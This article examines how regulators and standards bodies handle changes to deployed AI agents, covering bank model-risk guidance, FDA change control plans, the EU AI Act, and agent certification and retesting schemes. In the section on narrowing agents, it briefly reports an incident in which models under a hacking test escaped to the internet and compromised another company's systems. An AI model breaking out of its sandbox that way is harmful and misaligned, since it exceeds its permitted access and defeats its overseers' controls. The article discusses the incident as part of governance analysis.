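Human oversight also affects the classification. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the agent and has the practical ability to intervene. If approving a claim took five minutes, approving all 1,000 claims would take about 83 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven full-time staff. The bank could instead require approval only for claims above $500 and have someone watch the rest. The OCC treats operating volume as one reason to choose one arrangement over the other, but a person who sees payments only after they are completed may not be able to stop a harmful one.

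### The regulators' reasons

In April the agencies explained the exclusion only briefly, saying that the technology is new and changing fast. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reads this as a signal that definitive guidance would be impractical for now. The OCC (2026), in its news release, also presented the revised guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk.

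Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation in a speech on 1 May. She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, until it covered basic AI applications. She said regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In the text published by the Federal Reserve, she expects other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation.

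In November the OCC added that AI can create or increase risks that banks already manage, so it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, a bank has an operational problem if its claims agent pays a forged invoice, and a compliance problem if the agent sends an unlawful refusal letter. The OCC does not require banks to set a separate "risk appetite" for AI, a statement of how much AI risk they will accept. It also points to benefits, including faster service, better fraud detection and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

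Before the revision, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, warned the White House's science office that unclear regulation was creating barriers. The exclusion makes clear that the model guidance does not apply to agents, but banks still have to work out what should apply instead.

The novelty of agents is a convincing reason not to write detailed rules, since a test that a regulator prescribed in April might have been obsolete by November. It is a less convincing reason to offer no guidance on monitoring, because a technology that changes quickly needs checking more often. The OCC wrote its own framework in general terms and intends to update it regularly, which suggests a middle course.

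### Agents that no department owns

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes the fullest case against the exclusion. It accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in networks where one agent's output becomes another's input, so a bad decision can spread through a process for which several people are partly responsible.

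The model-risk team might leave the claims agent out of the inventory because it isn't a model under SR 26-2. Procurement would examine the contract with the provider, security would check the agent's access to the bank's systems, and compliance would review the wording of its refusal letters. All of them could do their jobs properly without anyone testing whether the agent refuses valid claims. The article proposes testing whether bank executives can name the person accountable for the ongoing performance of each agent in a critical process.

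It adds that banks may have little outside protection if an agent fails. Vendor contracts cap the provider's liability at 12 months of fees, and insurers can now use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes the resulting rulebook more harshly, saying it "no longer covers what banks actually do". This goes too far, because banks still use many statistical and non-generative AI models that fall under SR 26-2.

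Defenders of the exclusion reply that banks' general duties have not changed. Stanley argues that banks must still address the risks even where the agencies are silent. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools they can use. Even the American Banker article concludes that existing departments, from procurement and legal to internal audit, must govern agents together. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that regulators had also begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. By October, regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

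The defenders are right that footnote 3 would give a bank no legal excuse for heavy losses from an unmonitored agent. But a general duty to be safe and sound doesn't specify which department should test the agent or how often, and a regulator can enforce it more easily once the harm is visible. Examiners' questions also have less effect if examiners can seldom follow them with formal criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make such criticism harder to issue, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

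The OCC's November framework partly answers the objection by giving examiners grounds to ask whether a bank has a complete inventory of its AI systems, an accountable executive, and someone with authority to approve a system at each important stage. But it is a guide for the OCC's own examiners, and the OCC supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use.

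Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general has asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agents from their guidance.

### The promised request for information

When the agencies excluded agents from the guidance in April, they also planned to consult on them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information, a public call for evidence and comment, "in the near future". It would cover model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies gave no date, and by early December 2026, more than seven months later, there was no sign that they had issued the request.

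Two other consultations are easy to confuse with it. The Federal Register's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came from the same three agencies and two others, five years before the exclusion. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), dated 13 November, gave the public more time to respond to proposed guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies. That proposal could still matter for agents, because a bank that runs an agent on a hosted model may depend on its contract with the provider to learn when the model changes.

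## The product-safety view: approve the product, agree changes in advance and follow it in use

Under the product-safety view, the law makes the maker responsible for managing changes to a product, instead of leaving this to each customer's contract. The maker shows that the product is safe for a stated purpose, gets agreement on planned updates, and keeps collecting evidence once customers are using the product. Regulators already treat medical devices this way, and the EU has extended a similar system to high-risk AI.

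One argument for treating agents as products is that the maker can see more of an agent's faults than any single deployer. If 500 insurers licensed the same claims agent and a fault appeared twice at each, it would look like bad luck to every insurer, but the maker would see 1,000 cases and could fix the fault for everyone. Another argument is that an agent's errors can hurt people outside the institution using it. When a hospital's software misreads a scan, the patient bears most of the consequences, despite having no say in how the hospital tested the software. Nagaraj and Lee, by contrast, start from the premise that the institution using a model bears the consequences of its errors.

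An approval covers a fixed product, so if every significant update needs a new application, makers have a reason to stop updating. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, counts over 1,500 AI devices with US authorisation by June 2026 and reports that makers generally lock them afterwards. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of EU law, attributes locking to the paperwork and cost of reassessment. It adds that a static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Requiring a new application for every significant update can therefore leave patients with an outdated device.

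### How a change control plan works

In December 2022, Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, to approve a device together with future updates that its maker describes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

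A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 text, FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. It also asks how often the device will change, whether software will apply the changes automatically, and whether every copy will change in the same way or adapt to local patients. The modification protocol sets the pass marks in advance and describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

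The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a plan allowed each version's detection rate to be up to five percentage points lower than the last version's, four updates could take a device from 80% to 60% without failing a test. Comparing each version with the original under the same limit would stop the decline at 75%.

The simplest change a plan can include is retraining on more data of the same kind. A plan may also cover new inputs, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine or the patient's age. It may cover some changes in use too, such as adding a group of patients for whom the maker originally had too little data. Every change must stay within the device's intended use. FDA will consider devices that keep learning in service, but suggests that makers limit what can change automatically.

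A maker will probably need a new submission for a significant change that the plan doesn't list, or for a listed change carried out differently from the protocol. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too. If a change causes a version to fail its tests, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing that version. Minor changes that don't need FDA's permission stay outside the plan, and the maker only documents them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the August 2025 version of the guidance also explains when a modification triggers a new submission.

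The plan has legal force once FDA authorises it. A maker that departs from it is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and FDA can seek seizure or an injunction. FDA also recommends that makers state on the label that the device has a plan and how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. An insurer with the same information about its claims agent would learn of a new version from the maker rather than from a rise in complaints.

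FDA expects makers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they release updates, but its adverse-event database is poorly suited to finding slow decline because, as *AEGIS* points out, gradual degradation isn't a reportable event. If a device went from detecting 55% of cases to 45%, each additional missed diagnosis would look like the misses doctors already expected. Finding the decline then depends largely on whether hospitals measure how well their devices work. For devices built on generative AI, FDA has suggested that it could require a performance monitoring plan as a condition of authorisation.

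### Fibresolve, from authorisation to version 2

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, is a useful example because both its authorisation and its first major update are public. The software analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung-scarring disease that doctors must distinguish from more than 200 related ones. It returns either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive".

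FDA first authorised Fibresolve for a narrow use. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* limits use of the results to clinicians qualified in lung disease, who must combine them with other evidence and can't use the software to rule out IPF. The main test used 137 cases with suitably thin scan slices. Fibresolve detected 55% of the patients with IPF and correctly raised no alarm for 82% of the others. The corresponding figures for a panel of five experts, who saw the charts and scans but no biopsy results, were 20% and 95%.

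FDA disagreed with how the study set its targets and saw only "a small probable benefit". The scans dated from 2005 to 2018, so as a condition of authorisation the agency also required Imvaria to run a study on modern images after release.

Imvaria applied to add a change control plan on 30 June 2025, and FDA cleared it on 7 November. The clearance from FDA (2025) allows a new model architecture, new training data and extra inputs alongside the scan, with age, sex and lung-function tests listed as likely inputs. Each new version must perform at least about as well as before on statistical tests like those in the original application.

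*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which Imvaria developed under the plan. Version 2 adds a second model that uses age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

They ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. In the 137 thin-slice cases, version 2 detected 23 of the 40 patients with IPF, compared with 22 for version 1. It raised 15 false alarms among the other 97, compared with 17. These differences could easily be due to chance. Across all 300 patients, version 2 detected 3.6 percentage points more of the IPF cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points fewer to 9.1 points more. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so version 2 passed.

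That margin is generous, because version 1 had detected 41% of the IPF cases among the 300 patients, and a 10-point loss would mean missing about a quarter of the patients that version 1 found. The test also reused the old scans, so it can't show how version 2 performs on modern ones. Imvaria's chief executive is a co-author of the paper, which dates the plan to the original authorisation, but FDA's clearance shows that Imvaria added it in November 2025.

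When FDA cleared the plan, it agreed to the kinds of change Imvaria could make and the test any new version had to pass, without knowing what version 2 would look like. This was possible because Fibresolve does one task with two possible answers, and Imvaria had 300 patients whose diagnoses doctors had already settled.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies product rules to AI in many fields. It treats a system as high-risk if the system is one of certain regulated products, is a safety component of one, or has a purpose on a list of sensitive uses. The list includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not settling household claims. The invented claims agent would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even though it decides 365,000 claims a year.

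Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 72 then requires post-market monitoring. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use the data to judge whether the system still complies.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. As with FDA's database, a slow rise in ordinary errors might never produce a reportable incident, so the provider has to find it through its own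 monitoring.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority. Their reports give the provider information it could not get from its own tests.

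A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the technical file are exempt from a new assessment. The exemption resembles FDA's change control plan, but the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. It is unclear whether "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" would be enough or whether the provider would have to specify the data, the test and the pass mark.

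The definition also affects who is responsible. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that gave a patient-sorting agent permission to cancel appointments could become its provider without changing the model.

Medical AI must also comply with the EU's device law, which has no equivalent exception. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change control plans to that law.

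The Act's original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Whether the duties already bind a company depends on the amendment, so a company should check the consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

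### Aviation's rule for changed tools

The American and European systems both depend on someone deciding which changes matter, and aviation has a precise rule for this. Engineers use software tools to build and check the programs that run on aircraft. If a tool's check replaces the engineers' own, a fault in the tool can let a fault into the aircraft. DO-330 is the standard for qualifying such tools, which means showing that engineers can rely on them for that work.

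Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) summarises when a qualified tool needs requalification. If the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are unchanged, the qualification carries over. If only the environment changes, the company must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the company uses an impact analysis to determine which parts of the qualification it must redo.

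Whether a changed tool needs requalification depends on whether the change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objective it supports, not on the size of the change. A company could redesign a tool's entire screen layout without affecting that relationship. But changing a single character, so that the tool flags values "above 10" instead of "10 or above", could let a fault through and would require requalification.

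Applied to agents, the rule would stop a deployer from treating a prompt edit as minor just because it is short, which suits cases like Claude Code's. But the rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an aviation tool. Engineers can often trace the effects of a line of ordinary code before they run it, but nobody can reliably do this for a sentence in a system prompt, so the insurer would have to test the agent to learn whether a change matters. In practice, it would need to run a short standard test after every change and use the results to decide how much of the approval to reopen.

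Zietsman accepts that aviation's methods fail for AI systems, because the link between an AI system's requirements and its behaviour is statistical and the same input can produce different outputs. Zietsman proposes applying the rule to the documents that govern an agent, such as its system prompt. Each document would name the events that end its validity, a date by which someone must review it even if none of those events occurs, and the person responsible. This resembles a certificate that lapses on change. It would remind the insurer to review its instructions, but an up-to-date system prompt is no evidence that the agent follows it.

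### VITAL and revalidation in drug development

*VITAL* applies lifecycle validation to agents themselves. Most of its developers work for the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA or the chip maker NVIDIA. Under *VITAL*, a test result supports a later version of an agent only if the configuration, data, tool permissions, task limits and pass marks are similar enough to those in the original test.

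A material change to any of these can therefore require revalidation. One of the framework's examples is an AstraZeneca agent that analyses how common a disease is and how doctors treat it. Its revalidation triggers are material changes to its data sources, patient selection rules, models, prompts, analytical tools, permissions or intended use, or to how its components pass work to each other.

A risk score determines how thorough the validation must be. Assessors rate the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its workings are to understand, and how much it could affect patients. The disease-analysis agent scores 8 for autonomy because it plans and carries out its own steps. Its work is easy to reverse and reconstruct, so the first two factors are 1. Its effect on patients is indirect, so the third is 1.25. The resulting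 score of 10 is at the bottom of the "high" category. Assessors are supposed to rate what the agent could do if a control failed, which may be more than it normally does.

The developers suggest that other industries could recalibrate the scale and replace patient impact with another kind of consequence. If assessors rated the claims agent 7, for carrying out actions within set limits, and gave it 1.25 on all three factors, it would score 13.7, which is also "high".

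The VITAL framework is based on 113 sources, seven groups of regulations and standards, and interviews with 18 experts between January and March 2026. Its developers found that existing rules cover monitoring and change control fairly well but contain much less on limiting an agent's autonomy, governing its tool permissions or reconstructing the steps it took. They then applied VITAL to four uses, two based on real AstraZeneca systems and two illustrative.

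This research gives good reasons for including these topics, but it doesn't show that the triggers catch harmful changes or that the categories are right. The developers call the formula's numbers illustrative. When they tried a milder set of factors, three of the four uses dropped one category. The claims agent's score would also drop, from 13.7 to 9.3, which is in the "moderate" category.

They plan a 12- to 18-month evaluation of three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. They also suggest a more direct test of revalidation, in which experimenters change an agent's model, permissions or data. Assessors would apply the framework before and after each change, without knowing whether the experimenters expected it to alter the risk. A good framework would require more validation after dangerous changes but would not reclassify the agent after harmless ones.

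### Can an agent's future changes be listed in advance?

A change control plan would be hard to write for an office assistant that reads its user's email, browses the web, writes and runs programs, and takes on whatever the user asks. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises the same problem for innovative medical AI, whose makers often can't anticipate the changes they will need.

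The Fibresolve case suggests that this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Imvaria could describe a test that any future model had to pass, instead of describing the model itself. An agent's maker could do the same if the agent's task were narrow enough to test. The table applies this approach to changes in the claims agent's configuration.

| Change to the claims agent | Could a plan cover it? |
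|---|---|
| The provider offers a successor model | Yes, if the plan fixes the test that the successor must pass |
| A manager edits the instructions | Yes, if every edit goes through the same test |
| The insurer connects a fraud-scoring service | Yes, if the plan names the service and limits what the agent may do with the score |
| The insurer raises the payment limit to $10,000 | Probably not, because larger claims may need different evidence and could count as a new use |
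| The agent's memory grows with each claim | Partly, if the plan limits what the agent may store and requires regular tests |
| The price list changes | Yes, as a routine update from a named source |

To test the successor model, the insurer might use 1,000 past claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The agent's error rate at approval was 1%, so an equally good successor should make about ten errors. Suppose the plan allows up to 12. A model with twice the old error rate would pass about 4% of the time, but an equally good one would fail about one time in five. With 2,000 claims and a limit of 29 errors, the worse model would still pass less than 5% of the time, and the equally good one would fail about 2% of the time. The test counts errors regardless of cost, so the plan would need separate checks for rare and expensive failures.

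The office assistant has no equivalent set of past cases, because its user may ask for something new tomorrow. A test on 2,000 emails would show little about how the assistant handles a spreadsheet. FDA also expects makers to assess how planned changes affect one another, and ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. A maker could still list some planned changes to the assistant, but no practical test would cover everything it does.

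The maker can narrow the permitted use until such a test exists. FDA did much the same with Fibresolve by limiting who could use it, on which scans and for what purpose. The maker of the office assistant could first seek approval only for arranging meetings, with access to one calendar and no ability to run programs. It could then apply separately to add expense claims, with a new set of test cases. The underlying model could do far more, but the approval would cover only what this product lets it do.

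This works only if something other than the model enforces the limits. An agent told to handle only meetings isn't narrow if it can still run programs. Even technical barriers can fail. *VITAL* cites an incident in which OpenAI's models, during a test of their hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. A maker therefore has to test the barriers as well as the agent's ordinary work.

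Narrowing also takes away much of what customers want from an open-ended agent, which is help with tasks nobody planned for. An insurer may lose little, since it only wants its claims settled correctly. A company that bought a general assistant would lose more, and its staff might turn to an unapproved one.

The model underneath a product can change even if the product's use is narrow. Imvaria controls Fibresolve's model and decides when to release a new version. But a company that builds a claims agent on a hosted model has to follow the provider's timetable for changes, so its change control plan would need a contract that guarantees enough notice to run the test, and a fallback in case the new model fails.

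## The certification view: certificates that expire, or lapse when the agent changes

A product approval covers every copy of the product, but two insurers can set up the same claims agent differently. One might let it pay $1,000 without asking anyone, while the other might only let it draft letters. Supporters of certification want an independent body to examine the agent as one organisation runs it, and to certify it for a stated use and a limited period. The certificate would end on a fixed date, or sooner if one of several listed events occurred. The insurer would need fresh evidence to get a new one.

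### What the certificate would cover

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed version of this idea in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the proposal. An Agent Reliability Profile is a signed record of the claim that one deployed agent works reliably within its operating boundary. Hsu and colleagues write the boundary as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

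| Part of the boundary | Meaning | Possible entry for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| T, autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, from T0 (reads and suggests) to T4 (acts without approval inside limits that software enforces) | T3, because it handles whole claims and passes uncertain ones to staff |
| O, operating domain | The use, data, customers and jurisdiction | Small household claims from existing customers in one country |
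| A⁺, permitted actions | What the agent may do | Read files, calculate payments, write to customers, pay them |
| A⁻, prohibited actions | What it may not do | Change bank details or cancel policies |
| C, control envelope | The safeguards around the agent | The payment system rejects anything over $1,000 |

Testers can show that any of these entries is false. The entry on actions is false if the agent's login would let it cancel a policy, even if it has never done so. The autonomy tier depends on what people actually do. If company policy requires staff to approve every payment, but the log shows them approving everything without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3 instead of the more closely supervised T2.

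The Profile also contains the evidence and a set of "floors", or minimum results. An agent that misses a floor gets no Profile, however good its average is. The insurer might require, as one floor, that the agent never pay into an account that doesn't belong to the policyholder.

Each Profile has an end date and a list of events that void it. In both worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts, the Profile lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Events that would ordinarily void it include moving the agent into a new domain, letting it take a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control, and changing the model in a way that could alter the behaviour testers measured. If a vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent, and the bank's governance committee sees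 the suspension the same day.

The Profile can be assessed at three levels of independence. At Level 1 the organisation compiles it from its own documents and settings, at Level 2 the organisation also tests the agent, and at Level 3 a qualified outside assessor runs the tests. Only Level 3 is independent certification. The overall level is the lowest reached across autonomy, domain, actions and controls, so an insurer that paid for an outside test of its payment limits but only described its approval process would still be at Level 1.

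Hsu and colleagues describe compiling Profiles for real agents as the next step, so nobody yet knows what one costs or whether two assessors would complete it the same way. They also leave open which changes need a full evaluation and which need only a partial retest.

### Expiry by date or by event

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that reviews on a fixed schedule are not enough for agents, and that financial institutions should reauthorise an agent whenever its model, its arrangement of sub-agents or the provider's settings materially change. The argument starts from the "verifiability gap", which is how far the evidence an institution has kept falls short of the evidence needed to justify a decision. An institution can close the gap by keeping better records, keeping a copy of the system that it can run again, or giving the agent less authority.

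Han's first study used 32 invented financial cases, such as loan applications and trades. Four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spanning 185 days, decided each case three times under the same instructions. The second release chose the same action as the first in every case. The match then fell to 29 of 32 cases (90.6%), with a different set of cases changing under the third release than under the fourth. Every change was towards caution, for example from buying a share to holding it.

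This supports retesting after a new release, though three changes in 32 are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 25%. It doesn't show that events are a better trigger than dates, because Han did not rerun the same release months later. The new decisions were not necessarily worse, either. A certificate that lapsed at every release would also have lapsed at the second release, which changed nothing. However, the institution could only have learned that by testing.

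Changes to other parts of an agent can matter more. In the second study, Han kept a small model fixed, removed the randomness from its answers, and compared one agent with a chain of ten. Each arrangement gave the same decision every time it ran, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A certificate that named only the model would have stayed valid after a switch from one arrangement to the other.

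The third study used an ordinary statistical credit model and real loan data. Han refitted the model with about a third more records, without changing the method or thresholds. The two versions ranked risky applicants above safe ones almost equally well, with scores of 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet 23 of 1,937 decisions changed. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%, below the 55% threshold, which changed the decision from refusing the loan to referring it to a person. An overall score good enough to renew a certificate would not help a lender explain the original refusal. The lender would need to keep the old model to do that, and a customer of a hosted service usually can't.

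In the fourth study, a small model with its randomness switched off produced identical records each time it was run on 32 real credit applications. It also approved all 32, including 12 that the credit model had refused. An assessor who checked only for consistency would have given the agent a perfect score.

Han makes a good case for putting the whole configuration on the list of voiding events. But the list only works for changes that somebody notices. The claims agent's memory fills up gradually, and its provider may change the service without notice, so an end date is still useful as a backstop.

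### Reusing old evidence on a new model

If certificates lapse often, the cost of each retest matters, and reusing material from the last one can reduce it. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such reuse on "visual skills", small programs that make a model zoom in on part of a screenshot before it clicks. A skill that helps one model may hurt another, so when the model changes, someone has to decide whether to keep or suspend the skill.

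Zhang and colleagues studied two model changes, from Claude Haiku to the larger Sonnet and from Sonnet to the still larger Opus. In a full retest, the new model chose where to zoom and then clicked. In a replay, it looked at the zoomed images that the old model had chosen and only had to click. The researchers used one set of desktop applications to decide whether to keep or suspend each of four skills. They then measured accuracy on applications they had held back, without changing those decisions.

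| Test set and change | Full retest: requests per skill | Full retest: accuracy | Replay: requests per skill | Replay: accuracy | Old decisions kept: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision, Haiku to Sonnet | 356 | 79.3% | 192 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| UI-Vision, Sonnet to Opus | 350 | 83.2% | 192 | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, Haiku to Sonnet | 180 | 85.9% | 96 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, Sonnet to Opus | 179 | 90.6% | 96 | 90.6% | 90.6% |

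Replay took a little over half as many requests and did at least as well. But no skill detectably went from helping to hurting after either change, and in three of the four rows, doing nothing gave the best available result. Zhang and colleagues stress that the experiment therefore can't test the case that recertification is for, in which something that used to work stops working. The results therefore don't show that replay is enough.

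Replay also did not test how well the new model chose where to zoom. In 4% to 18% of tasks, none of the old model's zoomed images contained the thing to click. In those tasks, the new model succeeded at most 9% of the time with the replayed images, but 21% to 45% of the time when it chose its own view. The insurer would face the same problem if it gave a new model the old model's stored policy lookups and weather records. It would learn how the new model interprets those records, but not whether the model would look up the right ones.

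The first row also shows that a full retest can miss harm outside the applications it covers. Two skills appeared to do no harm on 96 tasks from 12 applications, so the retest kept them. On other applications, they lowered Sonnet's accuracy by 5.6 and 10.4 percentage points. Similarly, an insurer that tested its agent on claims from a dry summer could miss errors in how it handles winter storm claims.

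### ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and the Illinois audits

Organisations can already buy AI certificates, but the best-established one does not cover agents. It certifies compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) make clear that certification does not guarantee the safety or performance of any specific AI system. The insurer could keep its certificate while its claims agent's error rate doubled, if it followed its procedures. The standard's strength is its oversight of the certifiers. A companion standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, including their competence and impartiality.

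AIUC-1 comes closer to the certification view because it applies to identified agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC described the process in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. It said that outside auditors assess an agent's controls and AIUC tests the agent repeatedly before issuing the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified vendor. The scheme's first authorised auditor, Schellman, was appointed only in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026).

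An AIUC-1 certificate obtained by the vendor is not an assessment of the insurer's own agent. AIUC itself told the Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that the institution using the agent remains accountable.

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring a yearly independent audit of the companies that build the most powerful models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the audits start in 2028.

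These details come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed Act (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Its audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Auditors check whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An insurer could learn from the report whether the developer of its model keeps its safety promises, but not whether the latest model refuses valid insurance claims.

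### Recertifying the claims agent, step by step

When the provider announces that it will retire the dated model version named in the claims agent's certificate, the insurer should already have a record of the whole certified configuration and of the person responsible for the agent. It should also store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Without these records, the insurer couldn't tell whether a different test result came from the new model or from an earlier change to the agent's instructions.

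The next step is to detect and classify the change. In this case the insurer learns of it from the provider's notice, while a daily comparison of fingerprints would detect the insurer's own edits. AIUC proposes treating a change as material if it could reasonably alter the agent's risk, weaken a control, take the agent outside its approved limits or undermine an earlier test result. A new model could do all of these. A routine update to the price list would probably need only a few checks.

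The insurer then chooses its tests. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the organisation can show which parts the change did not affect. The payment system sits outside the model, so one attempt to pay $1,001 may be enough to confirm that its limit still works. The quality of decisions needs a fuller test, so the insurer runs the whole agent, including its lookups, on 1,000 stored claims with known correct outcomes, using a copy that can't send money. Staff should not have used these claims to adjust the agent's instructions for the new model, because the agent would then do better on them than on new claims. The insurer also tests the agent with forged invoices and hidden instructions, and sets a minimum score for each.

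The old version made ten errors on these claims. The new version fixes eight of those errors and makes 12 new ones.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 978 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 2 |

Errors therefore rise from 10 to 14, which raises the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. Because both versions decided the same claims, the uncertainty depends on the 20 claims that only one version got right. The standard error of the change is √(12 + 8 − (12 − 8)²/1,000) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.45 points. The 95% interval is 0.4 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.5 to +1.3 points.

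The insurer decided beforehand to accept at most 0.5 points of worsening and required the whole interval to lie below that limit. The interval reaches 1.3, so the new version fails. It would also fail the simpler limit of 12 errors suggested earlier for a change control plan. The interval includes zero, so the test found no significant difference, but the data are also compatible with 13 more wrong decisions a day, which would more than double the present number. If finding no significant difference were enough to pass, the easiest way to get a bad model certified would be to test it on very few claims.

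The rule also often rejects good models. If the two versions were equally accurate but differed on 2% of claims, the new one would pass a 1,000-claim test only about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five would take about 6,300 claims. Staff would need to examine only the claims on which the versions disagree. When both make the same decision, they are either both right or both wrong, so the claim can't affect the difference in accuracy between them. Checking only the disagreements doesn't reveal errors that the versions share, so the insurer still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

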